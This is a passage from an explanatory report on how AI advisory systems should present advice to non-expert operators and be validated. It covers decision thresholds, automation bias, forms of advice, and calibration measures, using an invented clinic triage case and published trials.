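# Simple interfaces and validation for non-experts who rely on complex AI advice

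## AI advice, the people who act on it, and how both are judged

An advisory system is a computer program that gives a person a prediction or recommendation to act on. Hospitals use such systems to read mammograms and to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Courts, child protection agencies and weather services use others, and pilots have worked with automated advice for decades. Many current systems are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Some are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and answer in free-form text. The operator, the person who receives the advice and acts on it, often sees only an indicator, meaning a colour, score, label or short message that stands for a much longer calculation.

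Good advice does not guarantee good decisions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed studies of AI support for physicians and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, the LLM GPT-4 scored 92 percent working alone on written cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76 percent and physicians without it scored 74 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result is interesting because physicians who could consult it still scored 16 points below it. AI support has worked better on narrower tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Testing the AI alone would not have predicted the result of either trial.

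### From input to outcome

In an invented case, a mother brings a two-year-old boy with a fever to a rural clinic two hours by road from the district hospital. The nurse who runs the clinic enters his age, temperature and breathing rate into a tablet and clips an oxygen sensor to his finger. From these readings, a model calculates a score of 0.14, an estimated 14 percent probability that he has a severe infection and needs hospital treatment. The designers set the threshold for advising action at 10 percent, so the screen turns red. The nurse has to decide whether to send the boy to hospital without seeing the score or how the model calculated it.

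The model turns the input into a score, the score sets the indicator, and the nurse sees the indicator and makes a decision that affects the outcome. Any one of these steps can fail while the others work.

The sensor can slip on a cold finger and give the model a false oxygen reading. Even with accurate readings, the model's advice can be wrong if the boy is unlike the children in its training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes this second hazard in cancer diagnosis, where a usually reliable model confidently predicts low risk for an unfamiliar case and a busy clinician, seeing no sign of trouble, does not question the prediction.

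A model can score patients poorly even when its inputs are sound. Sánchez cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model already in hospital use, which found an area under the curve of 0.63. This means the model had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.0.

A display can mislead even when everything behind it works. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. According to an account quoted in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009), the pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "–33", but in the active mode the same digits commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The nurse's red screen is open to the same confusion if its designers mean "refer today" and she reads "this child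 is probably gravely ill". Mosier also argues that designers who wanted easy, intuitive cockpit displays often buried the data pilots would need to check them, a drawback shared by any simple indicator.

In the GPT-4 trial, the operator's decision was the step that failed. The physicians had a strong source of advice, but their scores barely changed. In the clinic, a nurse who has seen a month of false red signals may disregard a correct one and keep the boy under observation when he needs a hospital.

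Even the right decision may not help if the family has no money for transport or the hospital has no bed. Evaluators therefore separate process measures, which record what operators did, from outcome measures, which record what happened to the people affected. For example, Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which software that marks possible growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Neither that trial nor a second one with 1,058 patients measured whether fewer people developed colorectal cancer or died of it. A good outcome is also weak evidence that the earlier steps went well, since most feverish children recover whatever colour the screen shows.

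### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is an operator who lacks the training to judge the advice, or the model behind it, without help. The nurse is one, even though she may have examined thousands of feverish children.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021), a framework for describing the people who need to understand machine-learning models, helps to explain how the nurse can be skilled and still unable to judge the model's advice. It separates knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the data domain (here, childhood illness) and of the milieu, the setting where the person uses the model. The nurse knows childhood illness well and knows her clinic better than any developer does, but she can't tell whether the model learned from children like those she treats, or whether to believe a score of 0.14. The engineer who built the model may understand machine learning but not childhood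 illness or the clinic. If the mother used the same program on her phone, she would have to judge its advice knowing her son and her home, but not medicine or machine learning.

The nurse can sometimes catch a wrong colour because she has other evidence. A boy who is limp and will not drink worries her even when the screen is green. The mother may have no such check, so a system designed for her has to provide more of the safety itself.

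Professional skill protects people from bad automated advice less than it seems to. In flight-simulator studies that Mosier describes, pilots who shut down an engine justified the decision by recalling several indicators of an engine fire that had never appeared. Mosier suggests that experience can lead pilots to see what they expect to see. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief with six non-existent cases that an LLM had generated. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examined incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, and likewise concluded that knowledgeable users can make obvious errors. In one trial, physicians trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous model advice, although Sánchez cautions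 that the evidence of such harm comes from single studies or weak designs.

### One thousand children

Suppose 1,000 feverish children visit clinics like the nurse's, and 100 of them have a severe infection. The base rate, the share of a population that has the condition, is then 10 percent. The results below are invented.

| | Severe infection | No severe infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red screen | 90 | 90 | 180 |
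| Green screen | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns give two measures of the model:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag: 810 of 900, also 90 percent.

The rows give two measures of what a colour means to the person looking at it:

- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 90 of 180, or 50 percent.
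- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are not true cases: 810 of 820, or 98.8 percent.

Half of this model's red screens are false alarms, even though a developer could truthfully advertise it as 90 percent accurate because it gives the right colour for 900 children in 1,000. A nurse who sees a red screen needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of red screens that are correct. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity measures this.

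Now move the same model to other places and hold its sensitivity and specificity at 90 percent. Only the base rate changes.

| Setting, 1,000 children each | Base rate | Red, infected | Red, not infected | Green, infected | Green, not infected | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital emergency ward | 40% | 360 | 60 | 40 | 540 | 85.7% | 93.1% |
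| Rural clinic | 10% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 810 | 50.0% | 98.8% |
| Village outreach visit | 2% | 18 | 98 | 2 | 882 | 15.5% | 99.8% |

The general rule, with every quantity written as a fraction, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

On the emergency ward, six out of seven children with a red screen have a severe infection, compared with fewer than one in six on the outreach visit. The meaning of a green screen also changes, and on the ward about one in fifteen children with a green screen is seriously ill. The real shift could be larger or smaller, because sensitivity and specificity often change too when patients are more or less ill than those in the original test.

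These invented figures are realistic. Sánchez reports a trial of 900 people in which an autonomous system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, reached a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. The Swedish breast-screening trial shows the effect of a low base rate even when false alarms are very rare. In its interim analysis, readers with AI support recalled 2.2 percent of women for further tests and found cancer in 6.1 per 1,000 women screened, so roughly 28 percent of the recalled women had cancer.

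All four measures apply to the colour produced by the threshold, whereas calibration applies to the model's probability itself. A model is well calibrated if, among many children given a 14 percent probability of severe infection, about 14 in every 100 turn out to have one.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

An operator over-relies by following wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. A nurse may distrust the tablet's advice and follow it anyway because the waiting room is full. Agreeing with the advice doesn't prove that she relied on it, since she might have referred the boy without it. Some researchers therefore record the operator's first judgment, show the advice, and count how often the operator switches.

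These labels depend on hindsight. If the nurse refers a boy because the screen is red and he turns out to have a mild virus, she has followed wrong advice. Her decision may still have been sensible if a wasted journey does far less harm than a missed infection. A count of over-reliance therefore shouldn't be treated as a count of bad decisions without considering the harm from each kind of error.

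The vocabulary comes from aviation human factors, the study of how people and cockpit equipment work together and how design contributes to error. Engineers had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human mistakes, but researchers began to find new ones. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) compared paper checklists with two electronic kinds in a simulated engine shutdown. The results suggested that crews gather less information when a checklist encourages them to rely on its indication of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the system itself.

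Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center, then worked with the psychologist Linda Skitka on what they named automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots in simulated flights, they and their colleagues traced it to the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that operators rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves. This leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows an automated instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

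Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulation with 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

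The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, against 83.68 without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of them. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Their total was almost the same as the aid's own 88 correct out of 100, so their oversight added very little. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

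The students were doing a laboratory task for course credit and had little at stake, so these exact rates should not be applied to a clinic. The mechanism generalizes better than the rates, because Mosier reports that simulator studies also identified automation bias as a factor in professional pilots' errors.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, noted that operators often do both. Medicine has since adopted the terms. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which for the nurse means a green screen. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* extends the concern to LLMs, arguing that a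 fluent recommendation makes the reader less likely to work out an alternative.

### The order of the work

Sánchez concludes that nobody can infer benefit from a model's accuracy alone, and that evaluators should measure clinicians with and without the system. That measurement should come late, because a field trial puts patients at risk from faults that simpler checks could have caught, and a colour based on bad probabilities will mislead even a nurse who understands what it means. The steps below therefore leave live use until the eighth. Designers can still return to an earlier step because of later findings, for example when a clinic's base rate changes and a red screen no longer means the same thing.

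| Step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the decision | Who must choose between which actions, and could advice change the choice? |
| 2. Check the probabilities | When the model gives 14 percent, does the event follow about 14 times in 100? |
| 3. Reduce them to an indicator | Which range of scores becomes which colour, label or message, and what should the operator do on seeing it? |
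| 4. Show uncertainty or refuse to advise | How does the operator learn that the advice is doubtful, and when should the system give none? |
| 5. Guard against over-reliance | What leads the operator to check advice that may be wrong without rejecting advice that is right? |
| 6. Test with the intended users | Do they understand the indicator as its designers meant it? |
| 7. Compare the advice with outcomes in a silent trial | On live cases, with the output hidden from operators, how often would the advice have been right? |
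| 8. Run a field trial | Do operators decide better with the system, and do the people affected fare better? |
| 9. Release and monitor | Does the system still work when patients, equipment, staff or the model change? |

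## Defining the decision and choosing the form of the advice

The designers of the nurse's tablet chose a 10 percent threshold and a red screen, though they could have used a different threshold, shown her the number or asked her to examine the boy again. Training data can't settle either choice, because both depend on what the nurse can do, what she can find out for herself and how much harm each mistake would cause.

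### What the nurse can do and check

The nurse can send the boy to hospital now, keep him at the clinic and examine him again in two hours, or send him home and tell his mother which signs mean she should bring him back. If the last bus to the district town leaves at four o'clock, waiting stops being safe early in the afternoon. Advice helps only when it can change which of these options she chooses. A red screen adds nothing for a child who is having convulsions, because the nurse would refer him anyway.

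Designers also need to know what she can check without the tablet. She can count the boy's breaths again, see whether he drinks and move the sensor to a warmer finger, but she has no blood test. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, an experiment with radiologists, suggests that she may not add the information the model lacks. The radiologists read chest X-rays with varying access to AI predictions and to the patient's clinical history. Without AI, the history improved their agreement with a fully informed benchmark most in the cases where it was most valuable, but this pattern reversed when they also saw the AI prediction.

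Suppose the boy's sister had meningitis last week and the model has no field for it. The designers shouldn't rely on the nurse to overrule a green screen for that reason. They can add a question about recent meningitis in the household and have the tablet advise referral if the answer is yes, whatever the score.

The time available to decide matters too. The nurse has several minutes with the boy, a child protection worker may have a day to decide whether to visit a family, and a pilot on a collision course has seconds. Someone with only seconds can't weigh a probability or look for more evidence.

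### From the cost of errors to a threshold

An unnecessary referral costs the family a fare and a day's wages and takes up a hospital bed, while a missed infection can kill the child. The threshold for referral should be based on how these two harms compare.

Let p be the probability that the boy has a severe infection. Let C_FP be the extra harm from a false positive, which means referring a child who did not need it, and let C_FN be the extra harm from a false negative, which means not referring a child who did. Both are measured relative to the right decision for that child, so a right decision has zero extra harm.

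- Expected cost of referring = (1 − p) × C_FP
- Expected cost of not referring = p × C_FN

Referral is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore:

act if p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a money value on a child's life. The people who set the threshold have to say how many wasted journeys they would accept to prevent one missed infection.

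The rule also works in reverse, giving the ratio that a threshold implies. The tablet's 10 percent threshold implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, then with a score of 0.14, referring the boy has an expected harm of 0.86 and keeping him has an expected harm of 0.14 × 9, or 1.26, so the red screen is right. A 50 percent threshold, a common software default, would have kept him at the clinic because it treats a missed infection and a wasted journey as equally harmful.

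A change in the ratio can make a useful tool harmful. Among the 1,000 children on the invented emergency ward, 40 of the 580 with a green screen had a severe infection, which is 6.9 percent. At a ratio of 9 to 1, that risk is below the treatment threshold of 10 percent, so green can reasonably mean "do not treat yet". At 19 to 1, the threshold drops to 5 percent, and children with a green screen are, on average, above it and should be treated. Because each miss now counts as much as 19 false alarms, following the colours does as much harm as 820 false alarms (60 false alarms plus 40 misses), while treating every child produces only 600. The ward would need to lower the cut-off for red or stop using the tool.

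The formula assumes that p is calibrated and that errors have the same costs for every child, although a wasted referral does little harm to a family that lives beside the hospital. It leaves out effects on other patients, such as a sicker child who would lose the last bed to the boy. If the hospital has run out of antibiotics, referral does less good, so C_FN shrinks and the threshold should rise. The formula also doesn't specify whose costs to count. The mother pays the fare, the health ministry pays for the bed and the nurse takes the blame for a missed case, and they might choose three different ratios. Designers should write down the ratio and who agreed to it, because the nurse can't work it out from a colour.

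### Five forms of advice

The same score of 0.14 could reach the nurse in several ways.

| Form | What the tablet might show | What is left for the nurse to do |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Refer today." | Carry it out, or find a reason to refuse |
| Signal to look more closely | "Examine this child again before you decide." | Find the problem and choose an action |
| Probability | "About 14 in 100 children like this have a severe infection." | Compare the risk with a threshold |
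| Check on her own plan | Nothing, unless she enters a plan that looks unsafe | Reconsider a decision she has already made |
| Result that needs no interpretation | "Severe infection detected: refer", as from a laboratory test | Collect good input and follow a fixed rule |

The probability leaves the nurse the most work. Unless she knows that the threshold is 10 percent, 14 in 100 may sound like good news. A check on her plan, which is how the AI Consult tool works for clinicians in Kenya, requires her to form her own judgment and interrupts her only when the program finds a problem. Its weakness is that she may come to treat silence as approval and make omission errors. A command and a result look alike on the screen, but the nurse is supposed to judge a command against what she sees in the child, while a result makes the diagnosis for her.

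### Commands and warnings in a chess experiment

Chess is well suited to comparing a command with a signal to look more closely, because chess programs play far better than people and anyone can measure the quality of a move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to professionals and including 36 with master titles. Each played full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI tool gave an "action signal", which revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an "attention signal", which marked such moments as important without suggesting a move. In the rest, the players had no help.

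Action signals, which told players what move to make, improved the immediate move most. But once the players were on their own again, they made more mistakes, took longer to decide and struggled to regain their rhythm. Although attention signals improved the immediate move less, the players slowed down to think and also played the following moves better. Both kinds of signal produced better results than none, despite the later mistakes after action signals.

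Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to lost effort, since a player who receives the answer stops thinking about the position. Another possible cause is described by Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A program chooses its best move on the assumption that the best possible moves will follow, but a human may fail to find them, so a sacrifice can leave an amateur in a position that only a grandmaster could win.

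*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes changing what the assistant optimises. In reinforcement learning, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected value of what comes later, which depends on who makes the later decisions. The paper derives that an assistant that may step in only once should recommend the move with the best expected result given how the human will play afterwards. If it may step in several times, it should favour the moments when the human's usual choice falls furthest short of that move. The tests used simulated players modelled on large numbers of online games, so they can't show whether real people would take the advice.

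If the decline happens because the player is making less effort, the designers should give the player more to think about. If it happens because the recommended positions are too hard, they should recommend easier ones. Medical advice can also be too hard to follow. A treatment plan that needs blood tests every four hours is poor advice for a clinic without a laboratory, even if it would be the best plan in a teaching hospital.

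Once the nurse refers the boy, she still has to decide whether to give a first dose of antibiotic and what to write to the hospital. If she stops thinking about the case when the red screen shows "Refer today", she may do both badly.

In the chess games, attention signals gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of action signals. Less experienced players gained less from attention signals and often needed more explicit help, which seriously limits the use of these signals for non-experts. The nurse can respond to "examine this child again" because she knows how to examine a child. The boy's mother would not know what to look for, so she needs to be told what to do. The quality of a command also depends on the model that produces it, and few medical models are as reliable as a chess program.

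### Commands when there are only seconds to act

Poulidis and colleagues say a command is the right choice for mid-air collision warnings, since the pilot has no time to weigh alternatives. Such a command can require a lot of calculation, as it does in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). MIT Lincoln Laboratory led the development of ACAS X for the US Federal Aviation Administration as a successor to the collision-warning system that airliners have carried since the 1990s.

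The version for airliners describes an encounter between two aircraft with a handful of quantities, including the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time until the two come dangerously close horizontally, and any instruction the pilot is already following. The engineers divided each quantity into steps, so that every combination of steps became one cell in a very large table. They assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to an alert or a change from one instruction to its opposite. For each cell and each possible instruction, a computer worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the expected penalty of giving that instruction. This method, called dynamic programming, takes account of every later instruction the system might give.

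All of that work happens before take-off. In flight, about once a second, the system estimates which cells match the current situation, allowing for sensor error. It then looks up the expected cost of each instruction and selects the one with the lowest. This is nearly always to stay silent. Otherwise, the pilot hears a short command such as "Climb, climb", "Descend, descend" or "Level off", and the cockpit display shows which vertical speeds are safe. The pilot never sees the table or a probability of collision.

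This extends the nurse's threshold rule to more than two actions by calculating the expected cost of each and advising the one with the lowest. The table also follows the principle that Narayanan and colleagues propose, because the engineers included the chance that a pilot responds late, so the system has to warn early enough for a real crew. Pilots may also get a signal to look more closely. The spoken alert "Traffic, traffic" tells them to look for another aircraft and prepare, usually before any command comes.

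Few fields can fully copy the approach used in aircraft collision avoidance. The movement of two aircraft depends on a few measurable quantities, and engineers can simulate millions of encounters without hurting anyone. Nobody can describe a feverish child's condition as completely, but a clinic can still use a similarly small vocabulary, in which each instruction corresponds to one action that the operator has practised.

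### A result that depends on a good photograph

IDx-DR, the eye-screening system whose accuracy Sánchez reports, gives primary care staff a result they don't have to interpret. It checks for diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild, the point at which a patient should see an eye specialist. Clinic staff take the photographs but don't read them, so the quality of the result depends on people who may never have photographed an eye before.

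*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system helps operators take usable photographs. The operator takes two photographs of each eye. Within seconds, a separate algorithm checks focus, colour, exposure and whether the right part of the retina is in view. If a photograph fails, the system shows the operator whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the system recommends drops to widen the pupil. The diagnostic algorithm runs only after the photographs pass.

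The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The operators were existing staff who had to attest that they had never photographed an eye, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decision summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. They received four hours of training and no more during the study. Of the participants, 64.7 percent needed only one round of photographs, and 23.6 percent needed drops to dilate their pupils. The system gave a result for 96.1 percent of the participants who had an expert reading.

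Abràmoff and colleagues published a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent, statistically corrected because recruiters had deliberately sought extra participants with poorly controlled blood sugar. The FDA's summary puts the uncorrected counts first. The system flagged 173 of 198 people with the disease (87.4 percent) and cleared 556 of 621 without it (89.5 percent). The difference is too small to matter for a clinic, but the recruiting has a larger effect on how likely a positive result is to be correct. In the trial, 72.7 percent of flagged people had the disease. Among participants not selected for high blood sugar, 19.4 percent (97 of 500) had the disease, and at that rate the published figures imply that about 69 percent of flagged people would have it.

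Each result has one next step. A positive result means immediate referral to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another test at an appropriate later date. If the system can't produce a result, the clinic must test again at once or refer the patient. This last rule protects patients because, by the published count, 10 of the 33 participants with unusable photographs had the disease, and a clinic that treated a missing result as negative would have missed them.

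An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute part of the drop to image quality, because newly trained staff took worse photographs than the experienced photographers who supplied the reference standard. The standard was also stricter, with wider, three-dimensional photographs that showed disease outside the system's view. Test results on clean data are therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform on images from a busy clinic. The nurse's oxygen sensor should be handled the same way as the camera, with a check for a weak signal and an instruction to warm the finger before the tool shows any colour.

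A result can mislead even when it needs no interpretation. IDx-DR checks for only one disease, and it did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient with glaucoma who hears "negative" may conclude that her eyes are healthy and skip the examination that would have found it. The trial also measured only the system's accuracy, and did not follow patients to see who went to the specialist or kept their sight.

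### When patients supply the input

Patients who use a symptom checker have to describe the problem, understand the answer and decide what to do, usually alone. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much two tools, ChatGPT and Ada, help them. Ada is a structured app that asks about symptoms, then lists possible conditions and recommends how urgently to seek care.

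The 600 participants lived in Germany and had no professional medical training. Each read one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. The researchers then showed each participant the result from either Ada or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and asked again. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, going from 54.8 to 54.2 percent.

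The participants never used either tool. Three members of the research team entered each case into Ada independently and used the majority result, and ChatGPT received the full description in one standard question. The trial therefore didn't test how well patients describe their own symptoms, and ChatGPT's result can't be explained by a user leaving out details. The experiment ran from 14 to 16 March 2024, so the ChatGPT answers come from a model more than two and a half years behind current ones.

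Most of Ada's benefit came from cases where self-care was the right answer. Participants recognised 13.1 percent of these before seeing Ada's result and 36.9 percent afterwards. In the ChatGPT group, the share fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. Recognition of emergencies rose in both groups, from 63.6 to 81.8 percent with Ada and from 68.2 to 90.9 percent with ChatGPT, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

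This makes the headline result harder to interpret. Counting correct decisions gives an unnecessary appointment the same weight as a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is 19 times as bad, an answer that frightens some people into seeing a doctor could do more good than harm, but the trial was too small to show whether ChatGPT's answers did. Some of the caution may have come from confusion. In separate interviews with 24 people, Kopka and colleagues found that some who felt overwhelmed by information, or who got advice that contradicted their own view, chose more urgent care to be safe.

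The result also doesn't show that structured apps beat LLMs in general, since the researchers chose Ada because it was one of the best performers in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of symptom apps ranged from 11.5 to 90.0 percent, compared with 57.8 to 76.0 percent for LLMs and 47.3 to 62.4 percent for laypeople. The worst apps were therefore much less accurate than laypeople without an app.

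*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied patients who used the Ada app in a Portuguese private hospital network, comparing what they planned to do with what they did. Among 363 patients whose plans physicians could rate, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0 to 35.3 percent after they read Ada's report. In a largely overlapping group of 382, 64.4 percent ended up with appropriate care. Between the plan and the visit, the app offered a "What's next?" button that led to services such as a remote consultation. The button may have helped more than the report, because patients could use it to act on the advice. But the study had no control group, and the researchers knew what happened to only 721 of the 1,470 people enrolled, so other explanations are possible.

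Developers can also combine the two kinds of tool. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) studied a design from the company Infermedica in which an LLM talks with the patient and a separate statistical engine works out the advice. This lets patients describe symptoms in ordinary words without relying on the LLM to judge urgency.

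A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences, registered as NCT07728513, still uses an LLM to give the advice but changes how it interacts with the patient. According to Tundra Space's registry entry, *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, earlier participants with a standard LLM did worse than people using conventional methods such as web search, because they shared incomplete symptoms and misread the answers. The new interface must ask targeted questions about the patient's history before it suggests anything, then present possible conditions, the rough likelihood of each, and a recommended level of care with a brief reason, all in a fixed layout.

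The researchers plan to enrol 220 adults, who will work through medical scenarios with either this interface or the standard one. Both groups will use GPT-4o and may also search the web, so any difference between the groups should come from the interface. The trial won't show whether the questions or the layout caused it, because the new interface changes both. As of 27 July 2026, the trial was still recruiting and had no results. It is expected to finish in July 2027.

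## Checking that stated probabilities match what happens

The designers of the nurse's tablet chose their 10 percent threshold by weighing missed infections against wasted journeys, and that reasoning holds only if the model's probabilities are right. Suppose only 8 in 100 of the children who score 0.14, as the feverish boy did, have a severe infection. Under the designers' ratio of 9 to 1, those children should stay at the clinic, but the screen turns red for all of them. Designers can find such an error by comparing scores with outcomes in cases outside the model's training data.

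### Stated and observed frequencies

The table returns to the 1,000 invented clinic children. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only five different scores.

| Stated probability | Children | Infections expected | Infections observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 120 | 6 | 6 | 5% |
| 14% | 50 | 7 | 4 | 8% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 22 | 44% |
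| 90% | 80 | 72 | 64 | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 124 | 100 | 10% |

A reliability plot shows the same comparison, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated model, every point lies on the diagonal. Here one point lies on the diagonal and four lie below it, so the model overstates the risk.

A real model gives hundreds of different scores, so analysts have to group them. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes a common method, which sorts patients by predicted probability, splits them into ten equal groups and plots each group's average prediction against its observed frequency. With the invented children, seven of the ten groups would contain only children at 2 percent, and the boy's group would be merged into a mixture of children at 5, 14 and 50 percent.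 Finer groups make sense near the threshold, where an error changes the advice.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

In the table, this is the same as adding up the differences between expected and observed infections and dividing by 1,000. That gives (10 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 8) ÷ 1,000 = 0.024, an average error of 2.4 percentage points. This looks small because the 700 low-risk children dominate the average, but the boy's group is off by 6 points and on the wrong side of the threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can also bring its ECE close to zero by always predicting the average. A tablet that stated 10 percent for every child would have an ECE of 0 but be useless.

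The Brier score exposes the useless tablet. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

A child given a 14 percent chance of infection adds (0.14 − 1)², or 0.74, if infected and 0.14², or 0.02, if not. Over all 1,000 children, the model has a Brier score of 0.040, and the tablet that always states 10 percent has a score of 0.090. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability its evidence supports. But the Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. If the model stated exactly the observed frequency for each group, its score would improve only from 0.040 to 0.038. The score also depends on the base rate, so it compares two models fairly only on the same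 cases.

These numbers are unreliable when there are few cases. Four infections among 50 children are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 19 percent, so a prediction of 14 percent could still be correct. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, report a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 10 percent of children have an infection, reaching that minimum means following about 2,000 children.

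### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Halving every score on the tablet would not change the children's ranking or the area under the curve (AUC), but the boy's 14 percent would become 7 percent and his screen would turn green.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of two models for predicting heart disease risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Framingham ranked patients marginally better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overstated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of a 20 percent risk over ten years, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 would have been selected for treatment using QRISK2, and 206 using Framingham. A health service that chose by AUC alone would have picked Framingham and treated nearly twice as many men.

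Statisticians describe such errors with two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope. Both work on odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 14 percent is 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or odds of 0.16. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* gives the equation in logarithms, and in plain odds it becomes:

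actual odds = e^intercept × (stated odds)^slope

With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the stated odds are correct. An intercept below 0 means that the model generally overstates risk. For example, with an intercept of −0.69 and a slope of 1, the actual odds are half the stated odds, so events given a 50 percent chance happen 33 percent of the time. A slope below 1 means that the model's probabilities are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, events given a 90 percent chance happen 75 percent of the time, and events given a 10 percent chance happen 25 percent of the time.

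Predictions that are too spread out often result from overfitting, in which a model too complex for its data learns random noise as if it were a pattern. When predictions are too high or too low overall, the cause is usually that the model is being used in a different place or time from the one it was developed in. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries developed on 5,677 patients in Europe and America and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The model had both faults, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

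*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* tested a tool much like the nurse's in two Kenyan hospitals. The study counted any slope of 0.7 or more as good and used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against. That test puts patients into artificial risk groups and gives a p-value, which doesn't show the kind or size of the error.

### Repairing the probabilities

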